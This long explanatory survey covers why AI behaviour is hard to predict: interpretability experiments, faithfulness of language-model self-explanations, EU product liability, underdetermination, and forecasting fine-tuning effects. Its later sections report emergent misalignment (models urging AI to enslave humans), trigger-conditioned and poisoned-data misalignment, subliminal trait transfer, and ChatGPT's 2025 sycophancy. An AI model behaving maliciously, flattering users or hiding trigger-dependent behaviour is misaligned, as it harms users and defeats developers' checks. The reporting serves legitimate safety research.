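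Some writers think that prediction must fail once a system becomes more capable than the people observing it. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people could not foresee what would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later gave a version of the argument that works by contradiction:

1. A system is more capable than an observer at some task, such as choosing chess moves.
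2. Suppose that the observer can always predict what the system will do.
3. The observer could then simply do whatever the system would do.
4. The observer would therefore perform the task as well as the system.
5. This contradicts the first premise, so the observer cannot always predict what the system will do.

The conclusion rules out only predicting every action correctly. An observer who predicts 95 percent of a chess program's moves could still lose to it, because the other 5 percent may decide the game. The third step assumes that the observer makes the predictions unaided. Anyone with a copy of the program can predict its moves by running it, without becoming a better chess player.

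More importantly, the argument is about actions that are better than the observer's own. Predicting a mistake doesn't give anyone the system's abilities. A weak player who knows that a program misjudges a certain endgame can predict its mistake there, but would only lose by copying it. The argument has more force when the failure itself takes skill, such as when a system finds a way around a restriction that its developers believed was secure. The developers may be unable to foresee the method because they could not have thought of it themselves.

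A common reply is that outcomes may be predictable even when single moves are not. An amateur playing a leading chess program cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Limits on what a program does can also be predictable. A chess program's bishops will stay on squares of their own colour, and a program without network access will not send an email. This reply is consistent with Yampolskiy's conclusion, which is that people cannot predict the specific actions a system will take, even when they know its goals.

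Predicting the outcome of the chess game depends on knowing that the program is built to win. With a learned model, people may not know what it will pursue in a new situation. Limits are more dependable here because they hold whatever the model pursues, provided the developers have identified every way around them.

### Early experiments with people

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people foresee what a model will do. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. For nearly every apartment, all participants saw the same prediction, so differences in their behaviour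 came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But this did not help them notice its mistakes. The model priced one test apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not, even though the formula showed the cause.

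A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In a third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note saying that certain apartments had unusual layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. They suspect that the extra information in the formula had distracted people from the unusual layouts.

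In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five ways of explaining two small neural networks. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Students predicted the networks' outputs before and after seeing explanations. The networks were right on half of the examples, so a student who always gave the correct answer would predict the output only half the time.

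LIME's local formulas raised students' accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from about 71 percent. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy by between 9 and 10 points when students predicted the effect of editing an input. The other results were too uncertain to show a benefit. With only 32 students, the study could have missed moderate effects.

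One of its examples shows how an explanation can be correct and still fail to help. A network rated a review positive, and a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The researchers then replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network rated the new review negative. The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it couldn't be used to predict this change. Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, and found no evidence that higher-rated explanations came with better predictions.

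Both studies gave people a particular output to think about. Developers often face the harder problem of finding a fault that they don't suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such faults on purpose. A **spurious signal** is something in the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. In one case, the team pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age from the altered collection. They measured how strongly a network relied on the signal like this:

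spurious score = probability that adding the signal switches the answer to the class it marks

They calculated this only for images that lacked the signal and that the network had put in another class. A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1.

The team then compared explanations of faulty and normal networks on images without the signal, which are mostly what a developer unaware of the signal would look at. If both networks produce similar explanations, the developer gets no warning. None of the methods could reliably reveal an unknown signal this way. When the researchers already suspected a visible signal, such as a tag or stripes, some methods could confirm that a network used it, but they did less well with a blurred background. Methods that highlight the important parts of an image also raised false alarms about normal networks.

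A study with 200 people supported this. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When the researchers did not mention possible spurious signals, none of the explanations helped participants detect the fault. Among participants who were warned, only one method helped, and only when the signals were visible. That method measures how much a network relies on a concept the user names. In these tests, explanations were more useful for checking a suspected fault than for revealing an unsuspected one, which limits their value for predicting unforeseen failures.

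### Language models that explain themselves

Unlike earlier networks, language models can explain their answers in ordinary language. An explanation may sound convincing, however, and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers therefore test whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions, a property called **counterfactual simulatability**. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim "because all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If the model instead answers that they don't, its explanation has misled the reader, even though its answer about dolphins was correct.

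To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers ask for two predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes them as:

prediction without the explanation = P(x, y, x′)
prediction with the explanation = P(x, y, e, x′)

P is the person or model making the prediction, x is the original input, y is the model's answer, e is its explanation and x′ is the new input. The explanation is useful if P correctly predicts the model's answer to x′ more often with e than without it.

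The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients whose records differed in one or two respects. Five other language models made the predictions. The self-explanations of all 18 models improved the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Because there is less room for improvement when predictions are already good, Mayne and colleagues also calculated the share of the possible improvement:

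normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. They varied greatly by subject, from 6 percent for moral dilemmas to 43 percent for diagnosing diabetes.

Depending on the model, between about 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

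*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of whether explanations are faithful do not suit language models, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. To measure how much this randomness limits what any explanation can achieve, Mayne and colleagues repeatedly asked two models the same questions and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew the most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible normalised gain was 78 percent and the measured gain was 36 percent. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91 and 35 percent. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent in both models.

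Explanations seem to help people predict a model's answers less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a change that such a small study cannot confirm. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People did best when the explanation stated a criterion that they could apply to the new question, but a plausible detail sometimes led them to abandon a correct prediction. When language models predicted the answers of GPT-4 and two other models, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger predictor and 30 for a weaker one. Experiments that use language models in place of people may therefore overstate how much explanations help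 people.

Patient records with a few named fields also make the task easier than it would be in ordinary use. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for surprising behaviour in real conversations. In one example, Gemma-3-27B described code that picks a random whole number. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", and with inputs of 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57 percent. The explanation that the model relies on names that suggest a range would therefore help a programmer foresee errors in other code, even though it leaves out what happens inside the network.

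Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test other kinds of explanation. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it also had a sparse autoencoder or either of two tools that describe activations in words. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but hardly ever that one caused the other. The team let the predictors read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment.

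They also trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, using about 37,000 examples for one and 40,000 for the other. Both models improved substantially and then predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. On new cases, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

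The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data to predict the behaviour of one of them, and the model predicting itself had no advantage. The outside model had little information about the other model's behaviour in the first study, but learned from about 24,000 examples in the second. That much evidence may be enough to remove a small advantage in self-knowledge.

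### Foreseeability in law

Courts may have to decide whether anyone could have foreseen a failure that the developer did not. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies first place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a legal news report, the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

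An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that harm occurred and that the defect caused it, but need not prove carelessness. The harm must be death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. A patient could claim for an injury, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a model could not claim for the lost money alone.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, and the cause is within the manufacturer's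 control. A company that retains control of a model therefore cannot avoid liability just because the model learned the dangerous behaviour later.

The state-of-the-art defence in Article 11(1)(e) is the part of the directive closest to the question of predictability. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". The company's own knowledge or expectations do not settle the matter. If an X-ray model fails on patients who are lying down, and an ordinary test with such images would have revealed this, the defence should fail even if nobody at the company thought to run the test.

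The relevant knowledge is whatever was available when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Control includes being able to supply updates, so a developer that can still update a model probably has to keep up with new ways of finding defects. The directive does not specify which methods count, so courts will have to decide whether a defect was discoverable if the only way to find it was an interpretability method that works on only some models.

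Opacity can also work against the manufacturer. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its role in the harm, the court must presume whatever remains unproven, if the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

Member states may keep existing national rules that exclude the state-of-the-art defence, or introduce new ones for specific categories of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Under such rules, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

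## Why training data does not settle what a model does on new inputs

A hospital may know every X-ray that its model learned from, and exactly how well the model does on similar ones, and still not know what it will do with an unfamiliar kind of image. The reason is **underdetermination**, the condition in which several different rules fit all the available data equally well. The argument has four premises:

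1. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules.
2. Training settles on one of them because of biases that nobody specified, which come from things like the starting weights and the order of the examples.
3. The rules give different answers on some inputs that are not among the examples.
4. Test data from the same source as the training data contain few or none of those inputs, so a test score cannot tell the rules apart.

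People who know only the training data and the test score therefore cannot be sure what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. They might be able to find out from other evidence, such as a look inside the model or a different kind of test.

### Sixteen rules for the same data

Suppose a hospital's model diagnoses pneumonia from four yes/no facts: whether the X-ray shows a cloudy patch, whether the patient has a fever, whether the patient is a child, and whether the image came from a portable scanner. These give 2⁴, or 16, possible cases. The hospital has never used its portable scanner on a child, so its records cover only 12 of the 16. In those 12, the patients with both a cloudy patch and a fever had pneumonia, and the others did not.

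A rule has to answer yes or no in each of the 16 cases, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. Each labelled case eliminates half of the rules that remain:

2¹⁶ / 2¹² = 2⁴ = 16

Sixteen rules fit the records perfectly. The table shows what three of them would answer for a child on the portable scanner.

| Child on the portable scanner | Rule 1: patch and fever | Rule 2: the same, but never for these children | Rule 3: the same, but always for these children |
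|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and fever | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Patch only | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Fever only | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Neither | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | Pneumonia |

In each of the four missing cases, eight of the 16 rules predict "pneumonia" and eight predict "no pneumonia". If the hospital sets aside a tenth of its records as a test, all 16 rules score 100 percent, and a million more records of the same kind would not change that. One confirmed diagnosis of a child scanned on the portable scanner would eliminate half of the rules.

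Real models have far more inputs. With 30 yes/no facts there are more than a billion cases, and a million labelled ones would leave the answer open for over 99.9 percent of them. Most people would still pick the first rule in the table because it is the simplest. Networks are also biased toward some rules, but nobody wrote those biases down, and they don't always lead to the same rule.

### One hundred copies of BERT

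In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pre-trained network and learned from the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that produces the final answer.

On a standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of copies agreed on 93 percent of the answers on average. The team then used a harder set of sentences, which McCoy and Linzen had earlier designed with Ellie Pavlick to expose shortcuts. A **shortcut** is a rule that works on the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. One shortcut for this task is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second sentence's words. It fails on "The doctor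 visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would get 50 percent of such swaps right, but the copies ranged from 0 to 66 percent, and their standard test scores gave almost no indication of which would do well.

Other failures hardly varied between copies. "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor", but none of the 100 copies got more than 4 percent of such cases right. Testing one copy on these sentences would have been enough to predict how the other 99 would do. So a failure that the training data do not determine may still be predictable from one trained copy, if training biases every copy in the same way.

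The good and bad copies also differ in where their weights ended up. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that grouping the 100 copies by their scores on the word-overlap sentences gives essentially the same groups as grouping them by "basin". A basin is a region of low-loss weight settings, separated from other basins by settings with higher loss.

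### Underspecification and shortcuts in medicine

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in models meant for practical use. They call a training procedure **underspecified** if it could return many different models that all have close to the lowest average loss on data from the training source.

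In one experiment, researchers trained ten models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in some of their random starting weights. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of these images did not easily explain the difference. Two of the models gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

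Ten models for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain the extra variation in all of these except one of the darker types. D'Amour and colleagues describe the result for that type as exploratory.

They distinguish this problem from cases where the training data favour the wrong rule. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that Winkler and colleagues studied in 2019. It relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors might have known things that the photograph did not show, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse on data of this kind. In use, however, the network would help decide whether a lesion was cancerous, so the marks recording that decision would usually be missing.

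The two problems need different checks. Training ten copies and comparing them can reveal underspecification, because the copies will give different outputs on some inputs. It will probably not reveal reliance on ink, because training encourages that reliance in every copy.

These experiments used classifiers with one narrow task. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds cases where the competing rules concern a chatbot's general behavior. A set of fine-tuning examples may fit both a narrow rule about one task and a broad rule about everything the model does. Developers have sometimes expected the narrow rule and found that the model learned the broad one, and sometimes the reverse.

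### Insecure code and malicious answers

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on faulty code could make it give malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. They called this **emergent misalignment**. A model is misaligned when its behavior goes against human values.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers discovered the misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. A model that had learned to write insecure code rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40, so they decided to check whether it really was misaligned.

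Researchers trained GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The trained model gave clearly malicious answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. A smaller version, GPT-4o mini, gave them after the same training only when the researchers asked for code.

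The team also trained models on other data to find out what caused the effect. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* and Quanta Magazine describe these comparisons.

| Fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|
| Insecure code without explanation | Malicious answers to unrelated questions |
| Secure code for the same requests | No misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | No misalignment on the original tests |
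| Answers to harmful requests | The model refuses less often, but gives fewer malicious answers to innocent questions |
| Insecure code only after a trigger in the request | Malicious answers only when the trigger is present |
| Lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 | Some malicious answers |

The comparison with teaching is the most informative, because the code in the answers was the same and only the stated purpose differed. Code with unexplained flaws fits both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "harm the user". When the user has asked for the flaws, the examples fit "do what the user asks", which would not lead to malicious answers elsewhere.

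Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found in *Conditional misalignment* that this control was less clean than it had seemed. When they trained GPT-4.1, a newer model, on the teaching data, it gave misaligned answers to questions that contained cues from the training prompts.

They found the same pattern when they mixed bad data with good. Two of the resulting versions of GPT-4o would have passed a developer's check that used only the standard questions. The first was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. It gave no malicious answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The second was trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code. Its rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent on the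 standard questions but rose to 22.3 percent when the instructions asked for answers in the form of a piece of Python code.

### The survey of researchers

Before publishing, Betley's group gave AI safety researchers who had not seen the findings a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

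After the result was published, many people said it was obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment*, an essay that collects the reactions, argues that most of them were misremembering what they had believed. One commenter, Colin Fraser, had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, but the result still surprised him. His prediction was correct, but it was too vague for anyone to know from it that they should test for praise of dictators.

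Asking people before they know the answer, with other plausible results on the list, is a good protection against hindsight. But the participants rated surprise rather than giving probabilities, so the survey cannot show how likely they thought the result was. It is good evidence that the behaviour was unforeseen, but not that it was impossible to foresee, since the field may have lacked the right theory.

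### Why does narrow training spread?

The best-known explanation is that the model learned representations of different characters, or personas, in pre-training, and that the bad examples strengthen a malicious one. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as bad code. So did reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer.

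They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", stood out. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. Fine-tuning on the bad advice had much the same effect on models that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the misalignment is not just a reversal of safety training.

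Studies of other models have found similar results. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent by strengthening single features. A search of a million web documents for the origins of these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) trained one small model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Three attention heads were among the five most important in all three versions. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs cut the misalignment rate from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial model, but only from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical one. This part of the study used only nine prompts.

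*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether emergent misalignment requires the persona. Nadaf identified a small set of persona directions in a model with 14 billion weights before any harmful training, then blocked them throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the block may have prevented the model from learning that behaviour at all, not just from generalising it.

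Strengthening one persona may not fully explain emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the earlier study, found that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that restoring them can make a model behave well again. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model also becomes worse at keeping different characters apart.

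The persona account describes what changes inside the model, but not why training produces a general change of character rather than a narrow change in how the model writes code. Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, suggests in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* that this happens because the training rewards malicious behaviour in one area and does nothing to push the model to stay well behaved elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues add that the broad rule is easier to learn and more stable than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe that finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they also test several schedules for changing the step size during training. None produced a model that learned the harmful financial advice equally well and stayed meaningfully better aligned.

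Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a public website. The answers with the most negative votes caused more misalignment, but even those with the most positive votes caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from fine-tuning of any kind, which can weaken earlier safety training.

In the more recent *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmless but false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 percent with slightly wrong training answers to over 60 percent with absurd ones. The fine-tuned models answered open-ended questions wrongly but still assigned more probability to the right answers in multiple-choice questions. *Knowingly Wrong* suggests that this inconsistency between the models' answers and their beliefs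 causes the misalignment.

To test this, they taught the model single false facts in two ways. One set of examples told it to assert the false fact, and the other described a world in which the fact was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This result fits their explanation, although the two sets also differed in wording and content.

Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that reported misalignment rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Nadaf could not reproduce the original contrast in the 14-billion-weight model's answers. Training on insecure code gave misalignment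 rates of 1.8 to 5.2 percent, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for the same code presented as teaching material.

The competing explanations are based on different models, data and tests, which makes them hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues conclude that the reason the effects of narrow training spread so widely "remains open".

### Traits that spread through numbers

A person reading the training data in emergent misalignment could see that something was wrong with it, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the data look innocent. Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, although the sequences never mentioned them. Misalignment could spread the same way. The effect occurred only when teacher and student shared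 the same base model.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this could happen. Suppose its answer to a number question is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Both weights start at 1, so the number answer is 2. Training the teacher to like owls more raises its b to 2 and its number answer to 3. The student starts from the original weights and learns to answer 3. This training raises both weights equally, to 1.5, so the student's liking for owls also rises to 1.5.

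A second student, with a different design, computes its number answer as a − b, with a = 3 and b = 1. It starts with the same number answer and the same liking for owls as the first student. When it learns to answer 3, a rises to 3.5 and b falls to 0.5, so it likes owls less. The two students started with the same behaviour and learned from the same data, but their liking for owls changed in opposite directions because their weights produced that behaviour in different ways.

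Large models are much more complicated, and what happens in them is still unclear. According to a Nature Asia notice about the version *Nature* published in 2026, the researchers call for further study of the mechanism, and the traits they tested, such as favourite animals, were simple.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The paper notes that the most reliable demonstrations used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose workings OpenAI does not disclose. If the effect depends on LoRA, developers could avoid it by changing the method, but they still could not have found it by reading the training data.

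### A surprise in a released product

The experiments above used data that researchers designed to be harmful or strange. Wang and colleagues mention sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as an example of undesired behaviour in released models. OpenAI published its own account of such a case in May 2025.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

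Helping users and pleasing them often earn the same rating, so ratings alone do not determine which of the two a model learns. The two differ when a user needs to hear something unwelcome. OpenAI released an update that made its model sycophantic after standard tests looked good and a trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. A suitable test would probably have caught the problem, so the surprise was due less to any limit on prediction than to the missing test and OpenAI's failure to follow up the testers' warning.

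### When intended training fails to spread

Good training can also change a model less than its developers intended. In the OpenAI study, about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove emergent misalignment on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. The models did well on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the coding tasks.

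*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about quick repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could again switch between good and bad behaviour.

Anthropic has had this problem when training Claude. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalized better, and reduced the model's own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour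 only in narrow contexts.

The training data in these cases fit both "behave well in situations like this one" and "behave well". Developers wanted models to learn the broad rule, but the models often learned the narrow one. With insecure code, models often learned the broad rule when people expected the narrow one. If we explained emergent misalignment only by a tendency to learn broad rules, we would predict the wrong result in many of these cases.

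### Simplicity, scale and missing theory

One reply to the argument is that some of the rules that fit the training data are more likely to be learned than others, because networks often learn simple rules more readily than complicated ones. In the portable scanner example, this tendency would favour "patch and fever" over a rule with a strange exception for some children, and the simple rule might well be right.

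But shortcuts are often simple too. Checking whether two sentences share their words is easier than working out who visited whom, and an ink mark is easier to detect than a cancer. What is simple for a network may also differ from what is simple for people. If Soligo and colleagues are right, general malice was easier to learn than a habit confined to code, which few people would have guessed. A preference for simplicity also doesn't always determine how a model will treat new inputs. All 100 copies of BERT had the same architecture and almost the same starting weights, but they treated swapped sentences very differently.

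The evidence that larger models trained on more data vary less from run to run is mixed and mostly old. D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 copies of a standard image network with 30 copies of a larger one trained on far more images. On pixelated pictures, the standard deviation of accuracy between copies was 2.4 percentage points for the smaller network and 0.8 for the larger. On low-contrast pictures, it was 0.8 for the smaller network and 1.9 for the larger, but the smaller network got only 9 percent of those pictures right, which left little room for variation.

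*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. After a correction for the limited size of the test set, the variance in error rate across runs was about 100 times as large for the larger model as for the smaller one. Training a leading model even a few dozen times would be extremely expensive, so there is little direct evidence about today's systems.

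If copies of a model varied less, their failures would be easier to predict, because a fault in one copy would probably appear in the others. The rule they shared could still be wrong. All the copies of BERT failed on passive sentences, and emergent misalignment was stronger in GPT-4o than in GPT-4o mini, and strongest in GPT-4.1.

The last objection is that these surprises may reflect a missing theory rather than a limit in principle. The four premises are compatible with this, because they concern only what the data and test scores determine. The result also depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the training procedure. Together with the data, these determine the trained model, apart from small rounding differences between runs. Someone who understood how they interact might predict which rule the model will learn. It is also possible that, as with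 a hash function, no method is much faster than running the procedure.

Some early results favour the more hopeful view. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on test questions, recorded before any harmful fine-tuning, to predict between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in its alignment scores afterwards. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the less a model believed the training answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became. On one set of questions, the correlation was above 0.8 in each of their four subjects.

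Before training, the second group also tried to identify which of their two ways of teaching a false fact would be more harmful. Two content filters flagged at most 2.2 percent of the examples in any of the false datasets. The researchers then measured how strongly the examples activated directions associated with traits such as dishonesty and manipulativeness. These measurements distinguished false facts from true ones but were about the same for both ways of teaching a false fact, even though one caused more misalignment.

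## Forecasting a model's behaviour from its training data

Even an unreliable forecast of how fine-tuning will change a model could help a developer decide which datasets to inspect more closely before training.

During 2026, several groups tried to make such forecasts. Some had a language model read the data, and others ran the data through the model they planned to train and used its activations. A third approach is to forecast how far a behaviour will spread to other subjects once the model has learned it in one.

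### Reading the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode such as sycophancy or deception. The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will make the failure mode more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

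Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one kind of bad behaviour in one field, such as business advice that praises a customer's bad ideas. The team kept only examples that a monitoring model did not flag as unsafe. Six datasets contain accurate answers on subjects like astronomy and serve as harmless controls. The other 16 come from two public collections of ordinary training data, and in ten of these the team replaced 10 to 50 percent of the examples with bad ones.

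To find the right answers, the team fine-tuned the models and tested them before and after with 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. Every question had one bad option, and each model answered it 20 times. A failure mode counted as having emerged if the bad answers increased by a statistically significant amount and by more than this threshold:

threshold = μ + K · σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change when the same model is trained on the harmless controls. The team chose K for each model so that changes from harmless data would rarely exceed the threshold. If harmless training raises the share of sycophantic answers by 1 percentage point on average, σ is 0.5 points and K is 2, an increase has to exceed 2 points to count. Without this threshold, an increase of half a point could have counted.

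For the final test, the team held back the five most capable models and nine of the datasets. The failure mode emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22 percent.

| Forecaster | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading language models that read 100 of the examples | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
| How often the failure mode usually emerges, ignoring the dataset | 0.71 |
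| Leading language models that also see results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| The team's combined forecaster | 0.80 |

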